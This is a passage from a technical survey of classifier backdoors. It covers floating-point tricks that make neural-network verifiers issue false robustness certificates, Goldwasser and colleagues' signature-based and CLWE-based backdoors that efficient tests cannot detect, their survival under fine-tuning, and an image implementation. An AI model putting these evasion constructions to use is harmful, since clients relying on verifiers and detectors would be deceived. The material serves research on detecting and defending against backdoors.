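- A faint pattern spread over the whole image needs a large mask, so its label doesn't stand out.
- A trigger that raises each digit by one sends different digits to different labels.
- A trigger can work on only one class. Di Tang and others showed in 2021 that such backdoors evade several detectors.
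- The trigger can differ from image to image. Anh Nguyen and Anh Tran trained networks like this in 2020, and a trigger made for one image did not work on another.

The last kind resembles the loan classifier's backdoor, which needs a different edit for each customer. A detector can look for the kinds of backdoor its designers thought of, but if a classifier passes, the client learns little about whether it has other kinds.

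### Malicious models on public repositories

The malicious models that security companies have documented mostly attack the computer that loads them. Some common model file formats can contain code that runs when a user opens the file. In February 2024 the company JFrog reported about 100 models on Hugging Face with harmful code of this kind, including one that gave an outsider control of the user's machine. By April 2025 another company, Protect AI, had scanned 4.47 million model versions there and flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, though not every flagged issue is an attack.

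These scanners look for code, so they would pass a file with a backdoor in its weights, which consist only of numbers. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed how easily someone could distribute an altered model. It edited a language model to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the original developer's. The edited model scored almost as well as the original on a standard benchmark.

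Apparently no one has publicly reported finding a hidden backdoor in a classifier in real use. The lack of reports is weak evidence that none exist, since held-out tests don't reveal backdoors and detectors miss many kinds. On the other hand, an attacker who can already run code on a victim's computer has little need for a subtle backdoor.

### What a certificate says about a trigger

A valid certificate rules out every trigger that fits within its radius, however well the trainer hid it. This is an advantage over a detector, which relies on assumptions about what the trigger looks like. But many triggers exceed that radius. A white square changes a few pixels by up to the full brightness range, far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so a network could have high certified accuracy and still contain a backdoor like those of Gu and colleagues.

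For triggers within the radius, the guarantee depends on the verifier analysing the same function that the client's computer runs. Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so just above $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, it can represent only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to $2^{24}$ gives $2^{24}$ again after rounding. Working from left to right,

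$$2^{24}+1-2^{24}=\begin{cases}0&\text{in 32-bit arithmetic}\\1&\text{in 64-bit arithmetic}\end{cases}$$

The result depends on the order of operations as well as the precision. If a computer using 32-bit arithmetic calculates $2^{24}-2^{24}+1$ instead, the large numbers cancel first and the answer is 1. In exact arithmetic, the answer is 1 in any order. Most verifiers, including the winner of the 2026 competition, assume that the network uses exact arithmetic.

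### False certificates for ordinary networks

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether this difference can produce a false certificate for a network that nobody has tampered with. They trained one small network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10 and checked them with MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They ran each network with five PyTorch implementations of the same layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs.

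They started from a certified image and dimmed it until MIPVerify could only just certify it. They then used the verifier to find the nearby image that came closest to changing label, and made random changes to that image of about 0.0000002 per pixel. Changes this small alter the rounding errors unpredictably, which is sometimes enough to change the label. They tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations, and found an adversarial example within the certified radius in 82 of the 320 cases. The implementation with the largest rounding errors, a fast method called Winograd convolution, accounted for 32 of the 82. Many of the other attempts failed because MIPVerify ran out of time during the search.

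CROWN, the faster verifier that uses linear bounds, did not falsely certify any of the same images. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones, because its bounds are loose enough to leave some room for error. That room is accidental, however, and Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false certificate under all five implementations.

These failures are probably of little practical importance for a network without a planted flaw. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for adversarial examples around every certified test image for three ordinary networks. The search found none at the usual radii, since most images passed certification by margins far larger than the possible rounding error. False certificates existed for images chosen to lie almost on the decision boundary,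 but only at radii of about two millionths or less.

### Backdoors that a verifier misses

An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding matter much more. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, added a backdoor to an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The backdoor raises the predicted digit by one whenever the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so an attacker can activate the backdoor from any test image within the 0.1 limit. The true error rate under attack is therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original network.

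The backdoor's switch depends on a sum like the one above. The deployed network adds the numbers in an order that gives the right answer, but the solver inside MIPVerify adds them in a different order and loses the 1, so it treats the switch as if it could never move. Both use 64-bit arithmetic, so the order alone causes the failure.

Zombori and colleagues tested other verifiers more briefly. Neurify classed all 1,000 images as "safe". Of 980 images, nnenum wrongly certified 180 and RefinePoly 33, and each left the rest undecided. ReluVal was not deceived, but it could run only on a small network containing just the switch.

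Running an attack as well as a verifier would have exposed the first version of the backdoor. PGD found adversarial examples for more than 30% of images, and another attack found them for more than 90%. But when the trigger depended on nine pixels instead of one, both attacks succeeded on less than 3% of images, as they did on the original network.

The unusually large weights in the simplest version are easy to spot, although an attacker can spread them over many layers. As a defence that doesn't require spotting them, Zombori and colleagues suggest randomly changing every weight by up to one part in a billion, so that the large numbers no longer cancel exactly. Ordinary accuracy stayed at 98.11%. About half the time, the noise disables the backdoor permanently. In a case where the backdoor still worked, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of test images. The defence takes little computation,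 but it targets this particular construction, and they expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

A verifier can still be deceived when its own arithmetic is exact. Murray tested a certifier that computes with exact fractions and has formally verified code. Murray altered an MNIST network so that large values inside it cancel completely in exact arithmetic but not in the network's 32-bit arithmetic, which lowered its accuracy from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found an image within that radius that the 32-bit network labels differently. For a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, the number was 370, or 7.9% of the certified images. The search may have missed others.

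### Backdoors that respond to the computer

Szász and colleagues built backdoors that need no trigger in the image. Their networks classify normally on some computers and mislabel nearly every image on others. They started from the same MNIST network and made some versions whose output depends on the precision of the arithmetic and three whose output depends on the order of addition. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit.

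The researchers tested the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two programming libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes (one image or ten). One network, running in PyTorch on a graphics processor, was 0.11% accurate when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% accurate when it classified them ten at a time. The change in batch size had altered the order in which the processor added the numbers.

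They then gave the networks to eight verifiers in ten configurations, using 100 test images and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| What the flaw responds to | Environments that activated it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Any with the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order, easiest to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

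When a verifier missed the flaw, it typically certified 94% to 97% of the images, as it did for the original network. Two of the successes on the easiest flaw were partly luck, because the verifiers' calculations happened to use an order that activated it. The last row is weaker evidence than the first, since none of the eight environments used an order that activated the flaw. Whether the certificate is false there depends on whether it is expected to cover every possible order or only those in use.

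Interval bounds are safe if the verifier adds numbers in the same order as the deployed network, but can fail otherwise. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding $1+1+2^{24}$ from left to right gives exactly 16,777,218, so the interval contains only that number. Starting with $2^{24}$ gives 16,777,216, which is outside the interval. Covering every order is difficult because there are more than 34 million ways to pair up even ten numbers for addition, and one unit in a network may add hundreds. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules such as "largest first" don't always give the lowest result, and suspect that finding the order that gives it is NP-hard.

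### Bounding the rounding error

A verifier can bound the error for all orders of addition at once instead of finding the worst one. In numerical analysis, the standard bound on the rounding error in a sum of $n$ numbers is about $(n-1)\,u$ times the sum of their absolute values, in whatever order the computer adds them. Here $u$ is the largest relative error of one operation, $2^{-24}$ in 32-bit arithmetic. For $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$, the bound is about 4, so a verifier that used it would not rely on the answer being 1.

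Murray applies this kind of error analysis to a whole network. The method starts from the lead $m$ of the top score over another score and a constant $L$, which limits how fast that lead can change as the input moves. In exact arithmetic, the label is safe within a radius $\varepsilon$ if $m>L\varepsilon$. The new condition is

$$m>L\varepsilon+E$$

where $E$ bounds the effect of rounding at every input within the radius. With a lead of 1.0, $L=2$ and a radius of 0.3, the label is safe as long as $E$ is below 0.4.

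The drawback is that some correct certificates disappear. The table gives certified accuracy for Murray's method and for GPUPoly, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and Fashion MNIST contains pictures of clothes.

| Network | Murray, exact | Murray, 32-bit | GPUPoly, exact | GPUPoly, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
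| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 74.46% | 52.13% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25% | 68.33% | 54.54% | 0.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The comparison favours GPUPoly, because it had to cover a smaller set of changes and Murray counted only part of its 32-bit rounding error against it. On CIFAR-10, Murray's method recovers some of the loss, reaching 27.52%, if the user also runs the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures the actual rounding errors. Certifying one image takes 2 to 16 milliseconds on a laptop.

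The method certifies nothing on the altered networks at the usual radii, which is the safe answer. Accounting for rounding loses no certificates on the ordinary networks in 64-bit arithmetic, but it loses all of them in 16-bit arithmetic, which many deployed systems use for speed. The current program handles only plain ReLU networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Murray has checked the theory by computer, but the program itself has no such proof.

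### Networks that don't round

Another solution is to build the network from whole numbers. In a binarised network, the weights are +1 or −1 (or 0, for a missing connection) and each hidden unit outputs 0 or 1. A unit in effect counts how many of its inputs have the right value and compares the count with a threshold. The count is the same on any computer and in whatever order the inputs are counted.

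In *Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, Jia and Rinard (2020) turned binarised networks into logical formulas and wrote a solver that handles these counts directly. It was 338 to 2,441 times as fast as a leading exact verifier was on ordinary networks of the same design. Building and solving the problem for one CIFAR-10 image took at most 0.18 seconds on average. However, the binarised networks are less accurate. The table compares the better of two binarised networks with the better of two ordinary ones.

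| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Certified accuracy, binarised | Certified accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.68% | 95.6% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.59% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 30.49% | 45.93% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 22.55% | 20.27% |

The binarised network is slightly ahead in the last row, but its accuracy without an attack is only 35.00%. Ordinary networks have since reached a certified accuracy of about 40% at that budget.

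Less extreme forms of quantisation, such as 8-bit whole numbers, keep more accuracy. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) proved that verifying such networks is PSPACE-hard, which most researchers believe is harder than NP-complete. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, attribute the extra difficulty to the unusually rich language in which the earlier paper states the properties to check. For linear conditions, which are enough to express ℓ∞ robustness, they prove that verifying a network with a fixed precision is NP-complete, just as in exact arithmetic.

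### Verifying the program that runs

A verifier could also analyse the deployed program itself, including every rounding step. General tools for checking software can already handle floating-point code, and they catch errors that an analysis assuming exact arithmetic would miss. For example, some networks use the function $x/(1+|x|)$ in place of a ReLU. In exact arithmetic, it never decreases as $x$ increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 as $x$ rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

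Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tested eight such tools on 912 small C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. The largest network in the test had 170,000 parameters, while verifiers that assume exact arithmetic have proved properties of a network with 138 million.

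A proof about one program also depends on the order of operations staying the same, which many systems don't guarantee between runs. *TAO* (2025) describes software that forces results to repeat exactly, but this slows the computation considerably and takes considerable engineering work. The paper instead proposes accepting any result within a calculated tolerance for each operation. This lets a client check that a provider ran the agreed network, but the client still needs a separate proof that the network is robust. If that proof covers only one order of operations, the client may need a new one after changing the graphics processor, the software library or the number of images in a batch.

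## 2022: a backdoor for any classifier, built from digital signatures

Before 2022, researchers called a backdoor undetectable if it evaded existing detectors. Goldwasser and colleagues replaced this with a definition that requires a backdoor to evade every efficient test. They then showed how to give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient black-box tester can detect.

### The formal definition

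The definition compares a cheating trainer with an honest one. Honest training is a procedure called Train, which draws labelled examples from a data source $D$ and returns a classifier $h$ that answers +1 or −1. The cheating trainer uses two other procedures, Backdoor and Activate:

$$h\leftarrow\mathrm{Train}^{D}(1^n),\qquad (\tilde h,\mathsf{bk})\leftarrow\mathrm{Backdoor}^{D}(1^n),\qquad x'=\mathrm{Activate}(x;\mathsf{bk})$$

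Backdoor returns a tampered classifier $\tilde h$ and the backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$. Activate uses the key to turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$. All three must run in time polynomial in the security parameter $n$. Together, Backdoor and Activate form a backdoor with perturbation budget $\gamma$ if

$$\|x-x'\|\le\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x')=-\tilde h(x)$$

for every $x$ in some chosen set, ideally all inputs. In the loan example, Snoogle runs Backdoor once, before it delivers the classifier, and runs Activate for each paying customer.

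The backdoor is undetectable if $h$ and $\tilde h$ are computationally indistinguishable for every data source. Black-box undetectability requires this only against testers who query the classifier, while white-box undetectability also requires it against testers who can read the classifier's weights. Both definitions are relative to a particular Train, so a classifier with an odd extra component can be white-box undetectable only if honest training also produces such components.

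Non-replicability is a separate property. It means that people who have seen the backdoor used still can't use it on new inputs. Suppose a bank employee collects 50 loan applications along with Snoogle's edited versions. If the employee can use them to work out how to edit a 51st application so that it triggers the backdoor, Snoogle has lost control of the backdoor.

The formal definition of non-replicability has to allow for ordinary adversarial examples, which anyone may be able to find. It therefore compares an attacker who can request backdoored versions of any inputs with one who has only the classifier. Each tries to produce two nearby inputs with different labels. The first attacker may not submit a backdoored input it received, since that would make the task trivial. The backdoor is non-replicable if requesting examples gives at most a negligible advantage.

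### Digital signatures

A digital signature shows who approved a message and that nobody has changed it since. Software companies sign their updates, for example, so that a computer can reject a fake one. A signature scheme consists of three efficient procedures:

1. Key generation produces a secret signing key and a matching public verification key.
2. Signing takes the signing key and a message and produces a signature, which is a string of bits.
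3. Verification takes the verification key, a message and a signature, and answers "accept" or "reject".

The scheme is strongly unforgeable if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible chance of producing a new message-signature pair that passes verification, even if the attacker knows the verification key and has obtained signatures on messages of its choice. A new signature on a message that was already signed counts as a new pair.

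A scheme that Leslie Lamport published in 1979 shows how this can work. It needs a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Before signing a single bit, the signer picks two long random numbers, $a_0$ and $a_1$, and publishes $f(a_0)$ and $f(a_1)$. To sign a 1, the signer reveals $a_1$, and anyone can apply $f$ to it and compare the result with the published $f(a_1)$. A forger who wanted to sign a 0 would have to reverse $f$. For a longer message, the signer does this for each bit.

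Each of Lamport's keys can safely sign only one message. Later cryptographers removed that limit, and by 1990 they had shown that any one-way function is enough to build a strongly unforgeable scheme. Online security depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, as t3n's *Das Cyber-Vorhängeschloss knacken* (2024) explains.

### A simpler backdoor without signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues introduce their construction with a backdoor that uses no cryptography. The trainer splits the input's numbers into $n$ groups and picks a secret bit for each group. The backdoor activates if the count of non-negative numbers is odd in every group with secret bit 1 and even in every group with secret bit 0. The sign of one chosen number then sets the output.

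Suppose the secret bits are 1, 0, 1 and the input is (0.4, −1.2), (0.7, 0.3), (−0.5, −0.1). The groups contain one, two and zero non-negative numbers, so only the last group fails to match. Changing −0.1 to 0.1 makes it match.

Any particular input activates the backdoor with probability $2^{-n}$. With 128 groups, a tester who tried a billion inputs a second for a year would have a chance of about $10^{-22}$ of activating it. This simple backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable without any hardness assumption. But anyone who reads the weights can learn the secret bits, and anyone who knows the groups can work out the bits from a single backdoored input. Either person can then use the backdoor, a weakness that digital signatures remove.

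### The signature construction

The cheating trainer starts with any classifier $h$ and doesn't need its training data. The trainer generates a signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, and treats each input as having three parts: a message $w$, a single bit $y$ and a space $\sigma$ for a signature. The tampered classifier is

$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if } \mathrm{Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)=\text{accept}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

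The verification routine runs beside the original classifier. On an ordinary input, $\sigma$ is just part of the data, so the routine rejects it and the output is that of $h$. If the signature is valid, the routine instead outputs +1 for $y=0$ or −1 for $y=1$.

The backdoor key is the signing key. Activate leaves $w$ unchanged, sets $y$ to get the desired output, signs $(w,y)$ and writes the signature into $\sigma$. If signatures are $n$ bits long, this changes at most $n+1$ bits, however large the input is.

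The change is hard to notice if the signature goes into the least significant digits and the message consists of all the others. For example, four pixels might have brightness levels 200, 113, 54 and 91. Halving each and rounding down gives the message: 100, 56, 27 and 45. Each pixel stores one bit of the signature, 1 if its level is odd and 0 if it is even. If the signature of this message is 1, 1, 1, 0, the attacker changes the levels to 201, 113, 55 and 90. Halving these and rounding down still gives the same message.

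A common type of signature has 512 bits. It fits easily in a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, and changes no pixel value by more than 1/255, well within the usual budget of 8/255. The total change has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.09. The bank's loan form is less suitable because 512 bits take up about 155 decimal digits, far more than Snoogle could hide in a requested amount and an income. Snoogle would need loan applications with more data, such as scanned documents.

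### Why finding the backdoor means forging a signature

The honest and tampered classifiers give different answers only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose some efficient black-box tester can tell them apart with an advantage of 0.10. A forger who knows only the verification key could then proceed as follows:

1. Build the tampered classifier from $h$ and the verification key.
2. Run the tester and answer each of its queries with this classifier.
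3. Check every query for a valid signature, and output the first one found.

As long as no query contains a valid signature, the tester receives exactly the answers $h$ would give, so it cannot tell the classifiers apart. To reach an advantage of 0.10, it must submit a valid signature with probability at least 0.10. The forger would then succeed with the same probability, which contradicts unforgeability. The existence of one-way functions is therefore enough for black-box undetectability.

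The same reasoning shows that the backdoor doesn't affect accuracy. If the two classifiers' error rates differed by one percentage point, about 100 random test inputs would be enough to find one where they disagree, and that input would contain a forged signature.

Reading the weights doesn't help anyone find such an input either, which is the main advantage over the simpler backdoor. The weights contain the verification key, but forging a signature is hard even for someone who has that key.

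To prove non-replicability, Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an attacker who has seen many backdoored inputs and produces a new adversarial example. The example can't contain a valid signature, because the attacker would have had to forge it, so it must be an ordinary adversarial example of the original classifier. An attacker without any backdoored inputs could also have found it, by generating a new pair of keys, putting the new verification key into the classifier and making backdoored inputs to learn from.

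The theorem assumes only that some one-way function exists, but an actual backdoor uses a particular signature scheme, and someone may break that scheme. Anyone with the classifier's weights could then forge signatures and use the backdoor. HAWK, for example, was a candidate for a US standard for quantum-resistant signatures. In July 2026 the AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a structural weakness that made HAWK's smallest version about 67 million times easier to break, according to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*. HAWK's developers withdrew it the next day. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the finished post-quantum standards.

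### Signatures as a defence

Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, had already used signatures for the opposite purpose, to protect a classifier. They start with a task and a vulnerable classifier, and change the task so that every input comes with a short signature of itself. The new classifier gives no answer if the signature is invalid and otherwise passes the input to the old classifier. An attacker who alters the input needs a signature for the altered version. An efficient attacker can't forge one and so can't find adversarial examples, but they still exist, because an attacker with unlimited time can try every short signature until one works.

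The classifier also needs the verification key, but a learner normally receives only examples. Garg and colleagues therefore generate new keys for every input and attach the verification key to it. To stop an attacker from substituting a different key, they encode it with an error-correcting code, so that turning one key into another takes more changes than the attacker is allowed to make.

Garg and colleagues constructed another task for classifiers that must always answer. On this task, an efficient attacker almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computing power can make the classifier wrong about half the time. They also proved that such a gap can exist only if some problems are computationally hard. Photographs don't come with signatures, so this is not yet a defence for image classifiers. Garg and colleagues leave open whether computational hardness can help with such practical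 tasks.

### What the weights reveal

The signature backdoor is not white-box undetectable, because anyone who inspects the network can see a verification routine running beside the classifier, and honest training wouldn't put one there.

Goldwasser and colleagues tried to make the routine look more natural. They chose a scheme based on lattices, in which verification means checking several equations of the form "this weighted sum leaves remainder $y_i$ when divided by $q$". A network can do this in four layers:

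1. Multiply every message bit by every signature bit.
2. Take weighted sums of the products, subtract the required remainders and apply a sine function, which is close to zero only when the result is close to a multiple of $q$.
3. Output 1 for each value that is close enough to zero.
4. Accept if all of these outputs are 1.

Attaching this to a deep network adds no layers, but the units that compute sines would look unusual in an image classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim to have proved that the addition would go unnoticed.

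Another approach is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is very hard to understand. This could make the backdoor harder to remove, but it still wouldn't be white-box undetectable. The standard guarantee, indistinguishability obfuscation, ensures only that nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two programs that compute the same function. The honest and tampered classifiers compute different functions, and honest training doesn't produce obfuscated programs. The paper left open whether a backdoor in a natural training method can be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable. Its other construction, which hides the backdoor in a network's random weights, is white-box undetectable but easy to replicate.

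### Inputs that are neither 0 nor 1

The proof treats inputs as strings of bits, but neural networks accept any real numbers. Shamir, in the talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, argues that this can make a cryptographic routine insecure once someone builds it from ReLUs. For example, the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2+x_3-1)$$

outputs 1 for the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the other seven combinations. Finding a secret combination of $n$ bits by submitting only zeros and ones can take $2^n$ attempts. With real numbers, $n$ attempts are enough. The attacker sets every input to 0.5 and then raises one input at a time by $n$, and the output is positive exactly when that input's secret bit is 1.

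In the published version of this work, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to break a straightforward ReLU implementation of AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, with a 100% success rate. With a signature backdoor, an outsider might find real numbers that pass verification without being a valid signature. Threshold units avoid this by turning every input into an exact 0 or 1, but a ReLU network is continuous, so it can't jump between the two.

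They solve this by pushing each input towards 0 or 1 and forcing the routine's output to zero if any input remains in between. Shamir says any real-valued forgery would then yield an ordinary forgery. This holds in exact arithmetic, but as with robustness certificates, rounding can break the guarantee. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, recovered a key from the protected version of AES with 128 queries in each of four floating-point formats. A small change blocks their attack, but nobody has proved the whole construction secure in finite precision.

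### Fine-tuning as a cure

A hidden backdoor can survive fine-tuning, in which the client trains the classifier a little further on their own data. Gradient descent adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the loss. The client's data contains no valid signatures, so the verification routine rejects every example. If the routine ends in a ReLU or threshold unit that stays at zero for invalid signatures, small changes to the weights inside it don't affect the loss. Their gradients are therefore zero, and fine-tuning changes only the rest of the classifier.

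Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a more general theorem. Anyone can rewrite a network $N$ as a network $N'$ that computes the same function but doesn't change at all under gradient descent, whatever the loss function. $N'$ contains three copies of $N$, each of which outputs 0 or 1, and a final unit that takes a majority vote:

$$\text{output }1\quad\text{if}\quad v_1+v_2+v_3\ge \tfrac{3}{2}$$

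A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed. Changing a weight in one copy can affect only that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. Slightly changing the final unit has no effect either, because the sum is always 0 or 3, far from the threshold. So every gradient is zero. The new network is about three times as large as $N$ and one layer deeper.

This theorem is less threatening than it sounds. Gradient descent can barely change a network that votes with hard zeros and ones, even without the extra copies. A client would also have reason for suspicion if fine-tuning changed nothing, since it normally changes an honestly trained network. The theorem covers only gradients. Adding random noise to every weight could flip two votes at once, and weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks weights even when the gradient is zero. The narrower result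 about the verification routine is a bigger problem for the client, because in that result the classifier responds normally to fine-tuning and still keeps its backdoor.

### A working version for images

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the signature backdoor for image classifiers. They hide a message and its signature in the lowest bit of certain pixel values. A decoder extracts both, and a verifier checks the signature. If it is valid, the verifier changes the classifier's answer to a wrong label.

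The experiments used two signature schemes. Ed25519 has 512-bit signatures, which fit into a CIFAR-10 image. Dilithium2, which should resist quantum computers, has signatures of about 19,000 bits, which fit only into the larger ImageNet photographs. Activating the backdoor lowered accuracy from 92.26% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet. If even one pixel of the hidden data was in the wrong place, accuracy stayed normal. The main drawback was that decoding and checking a Dilithium2 signature made classification up to 25.8 times slower.

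But their version seems to lose non-replicability. Goldwasser and colleagues sign the rest of the input, so a signature for one input is useless for another. Ngo and colleagues sign only a short text and the image's correct label, both stored in the image. As they describe it, the signature doesn't cover the rest of the image. Someone who had one backdoored image and knew which pixels to copy could transfer the text, label and signature to a different image, and the verifier would accept them.

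Ngo and colleagues also propose three ways a model's owner could use the same mechanism. The owner can watermark a model to prove ownership, by giving an auditor 100 images with deliberately wrong labels that the model reproduces only when it receives valid signatures. The owner can make the model give useless answers to anyone without a key. The owner can also give each of 100 users a copy that reproduces a different set of wrong labels, and so trace a leaked copy to the user who leaked it. The table shows accuracy on the labels used in each test.

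| Use | CIFAR-10, right key | CIFAR-10, wrong key | ImageNet, right key | ImageNet, wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 100% | 14% | 100% | 0% |
| User authentication | 92.26% | 9.91% | 80.11% | 0.09% |
| Leak tracking | 100% | 10.04% | 100% | 0.10% |

The watermark survives any fine-tuning of the classifier, because the verifier is a separate block that fine-tuning doesn't change. For the same reason, a thief who has the files can delete the verifier and keep the classifier. All three uses therefore work only if other people can query the model but not open it. Even then, a thief could train a new model without the watermark on the watermarked model's answers.

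## 2022: a backdoor hidden in the random weights of a shallow network

Anyone who inspects a network with a signature backdoor can see the verification routine. In the same paper, Goldwasser and colleagues built a second backdoor that adds nothing to the network. It targets a training method that starts by choosing most of the weights at random. The cheating trainer runs this method on the client's data as the client asked, and tampers only with the random numbers.

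### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method, called random Fourier features, in 2007. It produces a network with one hidden layer. Each of the $m$ hidden units, or features, multiplies the $d$ input numbers by random weights, adds a random constant and takes a cosine:

$$\phi_i(x)=\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in $g_i$ come from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The quantity $\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i$ is the feature's phase, measured in whole turns. Adding whole turns doesn't change the cosine, so a phase of 3.1 gives the same value as a phase of 0.1.

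The random weights never change. Training sets only the weights $w_i$ of the last layer, and the classifier returns the sign of a weighted sum:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\phi_i(x)\Big)$$

This works because random features measure how similar two inputs are. If $x$ and $x'$ are an ℓ2 distance $r$ apart, the average of $2\phi_i(x)\phi_i(x')$ over many features is close to $e^{-2\pi^2r^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs, 0.82 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at a distance of 0.5. So the last layer can learn to give nearby inputs the same label if the client scales the data so that similar inputs are much less than 0.5 apart. On a large dataset, using random features is far faster than computing every similarity exactly.

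### Continuous learning with errors

The cheating trainer needs weights that look Gaussian but have a secret structure. Cryptographers already had a suitable source in the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The solver receives many equations, each giving the approximate remainder when a weighted sum of secret whole numbers is divided by $q$, and must find the secret numbers. Ordinary algebra would be enough if the remainders were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when they contain small errors, and many cryptographic schemes depend on that difficulty.

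Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, defined a version with real numbers, CLWE. The solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ consists of $n$ Gaussian numbers and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,s\rangle+e \pmod 1$$

The secret $s$ is a direction in $n$-dimensional space, $e$ is a small Gaussian error with standard deviation $\beta$, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

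If we keep only the vectors $y$ for which $z$ is close to 1/2, then $\gamma\langle y,s\rangle$ must be close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5, so the vectors lie in thin parallel layers at right angles to $s$. The layers are $1/\gamma$ apart and about $\beta/\gamma$ thick. In every direction at right angles to $s$, the vectors follow an ordinary Gaussian distribution. Cryptographers call the overall distribution "Gaussian pancakes". With $\gamma=20$ and $\beta=0.01$, the layers are 0.05 apart and about 0.0005 thick.

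Anyone who knows $s$ can see the layers immediately, but someone looking along a slightly different direction sees each layer blurred by the Gaussian spread in the other directions. When the layers are 0.05 apart, an error of three degrees blurs them completely, and in 100 dimensions fewer than one direction in $10^{120}$ is within three degrees of $s$.

The spectral signature test from 2018 doesn't help either. It looks for a direction with unusually high variance, but the variance along $s$ is almost exactly 1, the same as in every other direction. Bruna and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds $s$ from tiny differences in variance, but it takes about $e^{\gamma^2}$ steps, or $10^{174}$ for $\gamma=20$. They also give an efficient algorithm for the case without errors, so the layers must have some thickness to hide $s$.

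The evidence that CLWE is hard comes from lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Bruna and colleagues proved that if $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ and $\beta$ is not too small, an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for problems such as finding approximately the shortest vectors in any lattice. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE that needs no quantum computer. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), a theoretical attack that Anthropic published in November 2026 lowered the company's confidence in specially structured lattices, but CLWE's hardness rests on arbitrary lattices.

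### How the key flips every feature

The trainer picks a secret vector $k$ as the backdoor key, then draws each feature's weights $g_i$ from the pancake distribution, so that $\langle g_i,k\rangle$ is very close to a half-integer. To activate the backdoor on an input $x$, the key holder submits $x+k$.

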